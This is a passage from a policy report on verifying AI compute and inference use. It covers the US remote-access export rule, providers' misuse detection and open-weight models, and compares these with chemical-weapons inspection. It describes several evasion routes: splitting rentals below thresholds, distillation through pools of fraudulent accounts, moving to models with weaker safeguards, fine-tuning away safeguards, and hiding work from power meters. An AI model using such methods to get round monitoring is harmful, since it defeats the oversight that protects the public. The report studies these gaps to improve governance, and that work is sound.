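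Data centres that already supplied this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions", which the rule does not specify. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements could be challenged.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, don't need a licence. Only this exemption requires an operator to know what the chips are doing. A customer could claim to be training a recommender while training a language model, and the methods described earlier for telling training from inference wouldn't reveal this, because both jobs are training.

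### The same threshold for training and inference

The rule makes no legal distinction between training and inference. Commerce wants to restrict computing power that Chinese companies can use for the "training or running" of advanced models, and the threshold counts the chips available to the customer, whatever they are used for. An operator can check that number in the contract. MIRI's proposed treaty, by contrast, depends on being able to recognise training.

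In practice, the threshold restricts training much more than inference. The table shows how long various jobs would take on 758 H100s, just enough to reach the threshold. It assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of their rated speed and that the model in the enzyme search uses 300 billion parameters per token. The protein figure comes directly from the chip-hours that Anthropic allowed.

| Job | Time on 758 H100s |
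|---|---|
| Training run of 10^26 FLOP (California's threshold) | 5 years |
| Training run of 10^25 FLOP (the EU's threshold) | 6 months |
| Training run of 10^24 FLOP (the limit in MIRI's treaty) | 19 days |
| Anthropic's protein design session | 16 hours |
| Anthropic's enzyme search | 4 minutes |

The last figure covers only the arithmetic, and real agents also spend time waiting for databases and other programs. Even so, a Chinese company could run either of the two biology projects and stay well below the threshold, because the protein session's roughly 260 chips total only 4.1 million TPP.

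A company could also stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. This would be of little use for training but nearly as good as one large site for inference.

### One customer, five operators, three countries

Suppose a Chinese company rents 200 H100s from each of five unrelated operators, two in Malaysia, two in Japan and one in Germany. Some of the operators already have other Chinese customers.

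| Operator | Chips this customer rents | Chips other Chinese customers rent | TPP for this customer | TPP for all Chinese customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Malaysia | 200 | 0 | 3.2 million | 3.2 million |
| B, Malaysia | 200 | 600 | 3.2 million | 12.7 million |
| C, Japan | 200 | 100 | 3.2 million | 4.7 million |
| D, Japan | 200 | 0 | 3.2 million | 3.2 million |
| E, Germany | 200 | 300 | 3.2 million | 7.9 million |
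| **This customer's total** | **1,000** | | **15.8 million** | |

The customer rents about a third more computing power in total than the threshold, but no operator supplies more than about a quarter of the threshold. If the threshold applies to each customer separately, none of the five operators needs a licence to serve the customer. If it applies to all of a site's Chinese customers together, operator B needs one, but only because of its other Chinese customers. The customer could replace B with another small supplier.

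Each operator knows the customer's name, how it pays, how many chips it rents and for how long. It can also measure how much data the customer moves in and out. None sees the other four contracts, and the licence requirement doesn't make them compare customer lists. Commerce wouldn't receive an application that showed the full 1,000 chips. The customer knows the total, and a broker that arranged all five contracts would too.

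The customer might use its own software to distribute requests among the five sites. Commerce could then argue that the sites had become linked data centres because they share work as one system. But the operators wouldn't necessarily know about the software, and the licence requirement depends on what they know. US export law also forbids actions intended to evade it, so deliberately splitting an order might be illegal, but someone would still have to notice the split.

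At the same speed and model size as before, the 1,000 chips could process about 114 billion tokens a day, enough for more than 500 enzyme searches.

To add up one customer's use, a common body would need every operator to report its small rentals, including the customer's ultimate parent company, the type and number of chips, and the dates. The OPCW similarly compares importers' and exporters' figures for listed chemicals. But its member states have agreed to send it those figures, while operators in Malaysia, Japan and Germany answer to three different governments. The register would also contain a lot of information about companies that have done nothing suspicious.

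### What billing and technical records can show

Billing records are enough to check the threshold at one site, because operators charge by the type and number of chips and the hours of use. They also put an upper bound on the computation a customer could have done. Running at full rated speed, 200 H100s rented for 30 days can perform about 1 × 10^24 operations.

Inspectors could compare the chips at a site with its contracts, much as OPCW inspectors account for a listed chemical. Suppose a manufacturer delivered 2,000 H100s, and the operator's records show 700 rented to Chinese companies, 900 rented to other customers, 250 in use by the operator and 50 under repair. That leaves 100 unexplained. If those were also rented to Chinese companies, the site would be over the threshold, so an inspector would want to see them. They could simply be awaiting installation. US officials would generally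 need the host country's consent to visit, but Commerce can refuse to license future shipments to an operator that doesn't cooperate.

The operator can also read the chips' counters, so it could often tell whether a customer was training a model. Rahman and Tajdari's method is easier to rely on here than under a treaty if the operator is honest and the customer is the one under suspicion. But operators earn money from large customers, so they may not want to check them closely.

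Neither kind of record shows who ultimately benefits. A Chinese company could rent through a shell company whose registered owner lives in Singapore, or buy capacity from a local reseller. The rule covers indirect supply, but to detect it an operator would have to trace who owns its customer and perhaps who owns its customer's customers. Payments from a Chinese bank account or a contract much too large for the customer's known business would be reasons to investigate further.

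### From a research proposal to an export rule

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies act as regulatory intermediaries, which would protect AI systems, keep records of large customers, check what those customers were doing and help to enforce the rules. The companies could do much of this with billing information and basic technical data, without reading a customer's code. Heim and Janet Egan had proposed in 2023 that the largest users of AI computing be subject to customer checks.

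The US government also tried broader rules. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. In September, it proposed requiring regular reports from American developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and from owners of very large computing clusters. It had not finalized either rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind both reporting requirements.

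President Biden's administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule that month. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It also controlled the weights of models that developers keep private (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Commerce announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and the new rule formally removes most of it, including the category for model weights.

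The US has also loosened its policy on selling chips directly to China. Since January 2026, Commerce has reviewed applications to sell chips such as the H200 there case by case, instead of presuming a refusal as it did before. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists checks on customers and on remote access among the conditions. Commerce also reviews applications under the November rule case by case, so neither policy is a complete ban.

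The November rule keeps the customer checks that Heim and colleagues wanted but uses them for a narrower purpose. An operator has to establish a customer's nationality and count its chips, but does not have to report large training runs. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close the same gap by law.

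### The case for the rule and the objections

The government mainly argues for consistency, since a licence requirement for buying chips achieves little if the buyer can rent the same chips abroad. Commerce says that Chinese companies could use this computing power to train or run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage or disinformation. The threshold spares operators from applying for a licence for every small customer, and they can count chips with records they already have.

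The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to enforce the rule but didn't write it. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen this happen before. This arrangement may help explain why the text leaves operators unsure how to count and what happens after the 90 days.

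Nvidia and American server makers also lose sales when a foreign operator can't serve Chinese customers. Parekh argues that the US government largely chose the Malaysian arrangement and had good reasons to. Chinese companies that can't rent American chips have more reason to buy Chinese ones, which would reduce US influence over time.

Other governments may object to needing American permission for business between, say, a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese customer. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the rule became public, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The US Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. These threats may persuade small countries to cooperate, but they also make it harder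 to set up the shared reporting that would reveal a customer's total use.

The rule is poorly suited to the dangers that Commerce cites, because it controls who rents computing power rather than what they use it for. A Chinese company translating films needs the same licence as one designing weapons, while a French company renting 10,000 chips for either purpose needs none under the remote-access provision. Licensing officials can ask a Chinese applicant about its plans, but billing records would not show whether the company kept to them.

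### Early evidence

The industry reacted quickly, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they couldn't deliver existing orders. Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis estimates that $12.58 billion of cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

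These reports suggest that the rule has already made Chinese customers riskier to serve. They don't show how much computing power Chinese companies have lost, and the halted shipments may be due more to the new licences for whole countries than to the limit on renting. The deadline for existing services is still more than two months away.

Smuggling could undo some of the effect. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, equivalent to very roughly a million H100s. Part of their evidence is that the servers China reports importing from Taiwan are worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of that gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. The trade figures also include servers without AI chips. The average price of servers arriving through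 Indonesia and Malaysia, about $350,000 to $450,000, is better evidence that many of them contained AI chips.

Chinese companies also have legal alternatives. Nanos and colleagues point out that these companies can build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, since the chips never leave the country. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move their training to China and run their finished models overseas. Many small rentals, each below the threshold, would be enough to run those models.

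## What model companies can see, and the open-weight models they cannot

A company that serves its own model can see what customers ask the model to do, while cloud companies that rent out chips usually can't. Every request to ChatGPT or Claude reaches the company's software as readable text, and the answer leaves the same way. Model companies already use this access to look directly for dangerous purposes.

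### How companies look for dangerous use

Checks start with the customer's account. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the documentation of four services that sell access to leading models: Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. All four tie each request to an account and keep records that investigators can trace, but this does not fully verify the customer's identity. According to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic can make users prove their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale of access or use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

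The next step is automatic screening by classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. They check requests and answers and can block those that break the company's rules. The model itself may also refuse. Anthropic does its screening on its own servers. OpenAI offers a free screening tool that app developers can choose to use, Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, and Google lets customers set how strict its filter is for four kinds of harmful content. A law that only required companies to filter answers would therefore work differently at each company.

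Companies also limit how fast each customer can use a model. Ansari reports that Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests a minute, while its highest allows up to 10 million input tokens a minute. At the highest tier's rate, one customer could send as many tokens in about 22 minutes as Anthropic's enzyme search used, so these limits wouldn't stop a project of that size.

Some misuse consists of requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of versions arrive from hundreds of accounts. Investigators look for accounts that share payment methods or send synchronized requests. They can then ban the whole group and warn other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

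### Stolen keys and thousands of accounts

The September 2026 report covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. In one case, criminals with suspected links to the data-theft group ShinyHunters stole a company's API key, a code that lets software use the company's account with a model provider. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account belonged to a genuine customer, so checking the customer's identity would not have exposed the criminals. In another case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

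The best figures on how users spread their activity across accounts come from cases of distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but it reports that Chinese developers used networks of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it names.

| Developer and period | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Average per account per day |
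|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 5 to 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | About 13 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |

The average Moonshot account made five or six requests a day, no more than an ordinary person might. If someone divided the enzyme search among the same number of accounts, each would use about 40,000 tokens, or 20 requests of 2,000 tokens. That volume would look normal, so the company would have to recognise the search from its content or from links between the accounts.

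Banning accounts doesn't necessarily end a distillation campaign. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic also describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Detection was sometimes fairly quick. Anthropic noticed a campaign by MiniMax, another Chinese developer, before MiniMax released the model it was training. But publicity doesn't seem to have deterred the others. In February, Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot of more than 3.4 million exchanges, and between May and July it counted over 23 million. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

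Strong safeguards on one model can also push misuse towards another. Anthropic reports that the developer Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and switched to an older Claude model and an American rival's model because their safeguards were weaker. Such reports describe only detected misuse, so they can't show how much the companies miss.

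### Twenty ways to govern inference

Ansari sorts the available methods into twenty types and rates how ready each one is. The top rating means that at least one major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use, so a top-rated method might still fail against someone trying to cheat.

| Readiness | Methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial technology exists | 15 | Counting tokens, tracing accounts, filtering answers, limiting use, suspending customers |
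| Two to three years away | 2 | Secure hardware that proves which model produced an answer |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Zero-knowledge proofs of inference |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

Ansari then assesses how well each method would work against twelve kinds of opponent, who differ in resources and role. Thirteen of the twenty methods are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources, and three against a user with the resources of a state, which fits the Russian case.

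Ansari rates 17 methods inadequate, three partly effective and none adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Most of the methods work through the provider's software, which a state with its own chips doesn't have to use. The three partly effective methods are secure hardware, signed records of the tools a model uses, and limits on use. The rating for limits on use seems generous. Ansari argues that a state would still need a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale, but a government with enough chips could do without one.

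The ratings depend heavily on the judgement of Ansari, who assigned all of them. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen methods and agreed with Ansari on five. The second rater was one step stricter on the other two, signed records of tool use and reading a model's written reasoning. Accepting the stricter ratings would reduce the fifteen methods to thirteen. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.74. It drops to 0.53 if a one-step difference counts as complete disagreement. With only seven methods in the sample, neither figure is reliable.

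The second rater checked only readiness, so the 240 ratings of methods against opponents are Ansari's alone. The evidence for readiness comes from the providers' own documentation, which shows that a feature exists but not how often it catches anyone. Still, the finding about states depends little on fine judgements, because a provider can't filter requests it never receives.

### A leading model that anyone can download

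Private users can also run a model without going through its provider if the developer publishes the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release wouldn't exceed what freely available models could already do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test on exploiting real software flaws.

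| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Most of the hacking ability probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Anyone looking for a better hacking model could also use DeepSeek's, so one developer's restraint makes little difference unless others do the same.

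Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it, and they can train it further. Ansari cites research in which such training disabled a model's safeguards, and it could presumably also restore some of the missing cyberattack knowledge. Filters and account bans still apply to a modified model only if another company runs it and keeps them in place.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI handled through its API at the end of March. Hosts can screen requests much as OpenAI does, and a government could require them to. But when someone runs a model on their own chips, no outside company sees the text.

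### How many copies 1,000 chips can run

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time. The chips running it have to hold all 2.8 trillion in memory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so instructions for running K3 give a good idea of the hardware K3.1 Pro needs.

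vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a setup guide for that inference program, gives an estimated minimum of 1,680 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight Nvidia H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, so one copy needs two such servers. Eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips are enough. GMI Cloud, a company that rents out chips, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving many customers.

| Hardware | Chips per copy | Copies on 1,000 chips |
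|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300, minimum | 8 | 125 |
| Nvidia H200, minimum | 16 | 62 |
| Moonshot's recommendation for large services | 64 | 15 |

The larger setup runs fewer copies, but each can serve more people. Even a small copy handles many requests at once. One configuration vLLM suggests for Nvidia chips allows 32, so 125 copies could serve 4,000 agents at once, about four times the number of sessions in the whole enzyme search. Very long texts would reduce the number of agents served.

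A single copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, running on sixteen H200s at 40 percent of their rated speed, could do the arithmetic for the whole enzyme search in about an hour. Inference is often much less efficient because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory, but even at a twentieth of that speed they would finish within a day. The model might not make the same discovery, since it is weaker than the best closed models.

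These numbers show gaps in the rules described earlier. MIRI's proposed treaty wouldn't require anyone to declare a cluster of sixteen H200s, which is enough to run one copy of a leading open-weight model. A Chinese company could run 47 copies on H200s at one foreign data centre without reaching the threshold in the US export rule. TechNode reports that the model also runs on Huawei's chips, which China can supply without an American licence.

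### How far open-weight models are behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days each open-weight model trails the first public closed model that scored at least as high on a combined index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, and several other major releases were roughly two to six months behind. On 3 December, Kimi was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. It scored 337, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

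Other methods give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cites Epoch AI's estimate of about four months. Mozilla promotes open software, but its estimate of the gap is slightly larger than Epoch AI's.

These comparisons all use public models. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the gap between open-weight models and the best existing ones is probably larger. The gap for a particular dangerous skill could also differ from the average.

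If the estimates are about right, screening by closed-model companies keeps a given level of ability away from unscreened users for a few months. In cybersecurity, software makers can use that time to find and fix flaws. A delay this short is less useful against dangers that take years to prepare for.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may shorten the delay before others can use similar abilities without supervision. Anthropic says that a model trained on Claude's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when few of the answers concern those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over. The company's efforts to detect distillation therefore also affect the length of that delay.

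### The privacy objection

Screening every request means that software, and sometimes a person, reads text that users may consider private, such as questions about illnesses, legal problems and politics. Ansari compares government-required monitoring of individual requests to surveillance of communications, and considers it unsettled whether privacy laws such as the EU's would allow monitoring detailed enough to enforce rules on use.

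The Moonshot case shows how far such monitoring can reach. According to Anthropic, besides collecting answers for training, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic's investigators found that one user, who they think was probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person. Another had revealed passwords for the systems of major Chinese companies. Both users believed they were using Kimi and had no reason to expect that an American company would examine their requests or describe them in a public report.

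Companies can reasonably reply that they have to process the text anyway to answer it, and that automatic screening spares most users from having a person read their messages. The objection to storing the text is stronger. Stored requests help investigators find patterns across accounts, but hackers can steal them and governments can demand them, including to find dissidents.

OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets some customers opt out of having their content stored. Google's standard period is 90 days. Short storage protects users, but it could prevent investigators from rereading the early part of a campaign that lasted three months. It would also conflict with Cankaya's design for outside inspection, which depends on stored data.

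Users who don't want a company to read their requests can run an open-weight model themselves. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to do this, but someone planning a crime can do it too. Stricter screening would probably push more users of both kinds towards models that nobody monitors.

### Why a company's screening isn't yet verification

Outsiders have to rely on the company's word even when its screening is careful. The company decides what its classifiers look for, how many alarms its staff investigate and which cases it publishes. It has a strong commercial reason to look for distillation, which helps its competitors, and a weaker one to investigate a large paying customer.

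An outside body could test a model company's screening without reading anyone's private messages by sending banned requests through ordinary accounts and counting how many the company catches. If the company caught all 300 random test requests, the testers could be 95 percent confident that it misses less than about 1 percent of requests of that type. Testers would find it much harder to imitate a campaign spread over 5,000 accounts, or a weapons project made up of questions that each look innocent. The test also would not work on a government that runs its own copy of a model, since the testers would have no account there.

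## Chemical plants and data centres compared

The table compares the CWC with rules for AI. No international body inspects data centres, so the right-hand column combines national laws with researchers' proposals.

| Feature | Chemical plants under the CWC | Data centres running AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules count | Amounts of chemicals that a site makes, processes or uses in a year | Operations used in training, or chips; no rule counts inference itself |
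| Threshold for declaring | 100 grams to 200 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 10^25 training operations in the EU; about 758 H100s for Chinese customers under the US rule; 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty |
| How inspectors judge purpose | They ask whether types and amounts fit the stated use, and look at the equipment | They would need the text of requests and answers, which only model companies and some hosts now screen |
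| Number of sites | 5,072 open to inspection at the end of 2024 | More than 500 large clusters known; no full count |
| Time to switch to a banned use | Probably days to months, for cleaning and new equipment | Seconds for a new request, minutes for a different model |
| Physical traces | Residues, waste, stocks, special equipment | None from a finished job, apart from stored data |
| Secrets at stake | Processes, catalysts, customers | Model weights, private messages, military work |
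| Who declares | Companies report to a national authority, which reports to the OPCW | Developers notify the European Commission; operators and exporters apply for US licences |
| Undeclared sites | Any member state can request a challenge inspection, but none has | No international procedure exists; MIRI's treaty would ban large unregistered clusters |

### Can quantities reveal a purpose?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) treats the quantity of a chemical as evidence of its purpose. This works well for mustard agent but badly for chlorine, which is so common that a large stock at an ordinary plant wouldn't be suspicious. Inference is more like chlorine, because the number of tokens a data centre processes doesn't show what they were used for.

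Dangerous work can also need less computing than ordinary work. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, studied disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and faked images. Puri divided real past campaigns into posts, pictures and recordings, and measured how much computing a small AI model would need to produce them. Ten Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2017, would have been more than enough for any of the campaigns. Puri also measured five legitimate jobs, including transcribing calls for a customer service centre and predicting protein structures for medical research, and each needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns.

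A threshold low enough to catch the campaigns would therefore catch these businesses and laboratories first. Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the work, but researchers have not fully established this. The study covered fraud and propaganda, and a chemical or biological weapons project might need more computing, although Anthropic's enzyme search also needed very little.

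The closest equivalent of the CWC's schedules might be a list of models with dangerous abilities. A state could declare where it runs each listed model and how much, and inspectors could ask why a company that does no biology needed a model that was good at virology. But the most capable models are good at almost everything, so the list would include the models that millions of people use for ordinary work. It would also go out of date quickly. Puri found that the model size needed to reach one fairly modest average score on a set of tests fell about tenfold in a year, so small unlisted models would soon match some of the listed ones.

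Inspectors could also compare a site's electricity use with its declared work, much as the OPCW looks for missing chemicals. But the energy each operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for undeclared work.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* uses measurements of Nvidia A100 chips to estimate how much hidden work a power meter could miss. In the worst case, a meter alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule designed to fool the meter hid at least 41 percent. Under the tightest restrictions considered, which include re-running the declared work under known conditions,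 the most that could be hidden falls to 5.9 percent. If that held across a site with 20,000 chips, the operator could still hide the work of about 1,200 chips.

### Can occasional visits catch work that stops in minutes?

Each year the OPCW visits about 3 percent of plants that make unlisted chemicals. These visits have some value because a chemical weapons programme is hard to clear away and can leave traces that last for years. In November 2018, inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a Syrian research centre in Barzah. The OPCW reports that six years later they were still asking where it came from.

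A data centre could switch to permitted work in the time it takes inspectors to travel from the airport. With five days' notice, which inspectors give most chemical plants, the operator could also finish a banned job and delete the output first. A surprise visit would be better, but it would still show only what the chips were doing that day. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready to use now, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a proposed scale of audits whose highest level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The scale's designers don't think anyone can carry out that level yet.

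Inspectors could use a visit better by checking the equipment that records the site's work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that they examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring, and visit only the largest clusters. This would also expose fewer trade secrets. Fear of such exposure led American drug companies to lobby against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes cameras and jointly guarded gates, so that nobody can move chips in or out unseen. According to the paper, the gates should be feasible within two years, because most data centres already have fences and cameras and the START nuclear treaty provides a model.

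With a sealed record, such as the fingerprints in Cankaya's design, an inspector who arrives in December can check what the chips did in March. Sparse random visits could then deter cheating at data centres much as they do at chemical plants. Without such a record, inspectors would mainly confirm that the site exists and has the declared number of chips.

### What chips offer that chemicals don't

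Computing is easier to repeat than chemistry. With the right records, an inspector can rerun an old request and check that it gives the same answer. The inspector can't re-create an old batch of chemicals in the same way, even though modern plants also log temperatures and flows automatically. Being able to repeat the work is probably the greatest technical advantage that AI verification has, although so far researchers have shown an exact match only for a small model.

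Chips also come from few suppliers. Epoch AI's ownership dataset covers chips from five companies: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. A register of chips could therefore start at the factory, whereas the ingredients of chemical weapons come from many producers. Chips also last for years, so a count of them stays useful, while a chemical plant uses up its thiodiglycol and has to account for each new delivery.

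However, the durability of chips also makes misuse harder to detect. Making a nerve agent uses up ingredients, and the missing chemicals may show up in a plant's accounts. Designing one with AI uses up only electricity and time, and the chips stay in their racks, so even a perfect inventory would not reveal it.

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's researchers find them by searching satellite images for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, as its *Methodology* explains. They have now documented 99 sites, from under 50 megawatts to more than 1,000. As of 3 December 2026, they estimate that these sites hold 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gave a figure of 44 percent for 86 sites in September. Adding 13 sites raised coverage by only about two percentage points, partly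 because the world total was also growing.

Epoch AI acknowledges that it is missing many sites below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of compute. At roughly 1.5 gigawatts per million H100s, 100 megawatts can power about 67,000, so a missing site can still be very large. Some Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of chips have no obvious cooling fans outside. Even when the researchers know a site well, they often can't tell which company uses it.

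Governments could use this kind of public evidence before they agree on a treaty. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check nuclear programmes. It rates a shared database of news, permits, patents and shipping records as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Compulsory hardware inventories for data centres score low because no central body exists to demand them.

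Such a body could also deal with an undeclared site more easily if the rule covered possession of chips. Scher and colleagues compare their ban on large unregistered clusters with the CWC's treatment of chemical weapons factories, which states must declare and may not operate in secret. An inspector who found an unregistered cluster would not need to learn what its chips had done to establish a violation. By contrast, a small undeclared chemical plant is legal unless someone can show that it serves a banned purpose.

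### What other arms treaties suggest

The CWC is only one model. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, presented at a research event held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms treaties from 1959 to 2015. These mechanisms are arrangements for checking that states keep their promises, such as a right to inspect.

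In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other in 95 percent of cases and an institution did the inspecting in 4.9 percent. In treaties among many states, an institution did it in 47.4 percent of cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that two governments can organise mutual visits but a hundred can't easily, and that rivals find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. They conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectors.

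The tenfold difference between two-state and wider treaties is based on few cases. If every mechanism belongs to one group or the other, the percentages imply that three of the 61 mechanisms in two-state treaties used institutional inspectors, compared with 18 of the 38 in wider treaties. The general pattern is still plausible because the explanation for it makes sense.

Institutions also used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other. The IAEA leaves cameras and seals at nuclear sites, and the test-ban organisation runs a worldwide monitoring network designed to have 337 facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues take this as support for continuous monitoring of compute, with visits as a backup. A camera can show that nobody has opened a container of uranium, and a seismometer can detect an explosion. The comparison with compute is limited because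 detecting dangerous AI use can require working out why someone did something that is usually allowed.

All ten clauses that forbid a state to interfere with another state's satellites and other means of surveillance, and all seven that forbid it to hide things from them, come from two-state treaties. Including such clauses in an AI treaty with many members would be new, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues think the treaty should have them.

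They also give three reasons why arms control is an imperfect guide to AI:

- **Dual use.** Sarin has no civilian use, they write, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An AI inspector would have to judge whether an ability is dangerous, rather than whether a substance is present. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because OPCW inspectors spend most of their visits at plants that make ordinary chemicals. But those inspectors can at least take a sample.
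- **Pay.** Inspectors at the OPCW and IAEA earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. The same number at $500,000 each would cost $50 million, roughly half of the OPCW's entire budget. Technicians could do some of the work, such as counting racks and checking seals, but testing a recording system against a skilled cheat would take expensive people.
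- **Speed.** The CWC's procedures from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little. AI abilities change within 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to revise their methods constantly.

The growth of computing makes the problem of speed worse. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a treaty required sites to declare at 500 H100-equivalents, a site with 150 that grew at that rate would reach the threshold in about a year. The treaty's list would come to include many sites that were once too small to declare.

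Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, particularly on how the OPCW works with industry. It would start with a monitoring network that collects power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and readings that companies provide voluntarily. Inspectors would make routine visits to the most important sites, and further visits when the network detected an anomaly or a state asked for one. An anomaly could trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another.

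The automatic trigger is a sensible response to the CWC's unused challenge inspection, but it needs a measurement that rarely gives false alarms. The daily power test described earlier would produce about 365 false alarms a year across 1,000 honest sites, and governments would probably not accept a challenge inspection every day. The trigger would also fail to detect misuse of an approved model. A state that wanted to cheat would be very unlikely to volunteer revealing data.

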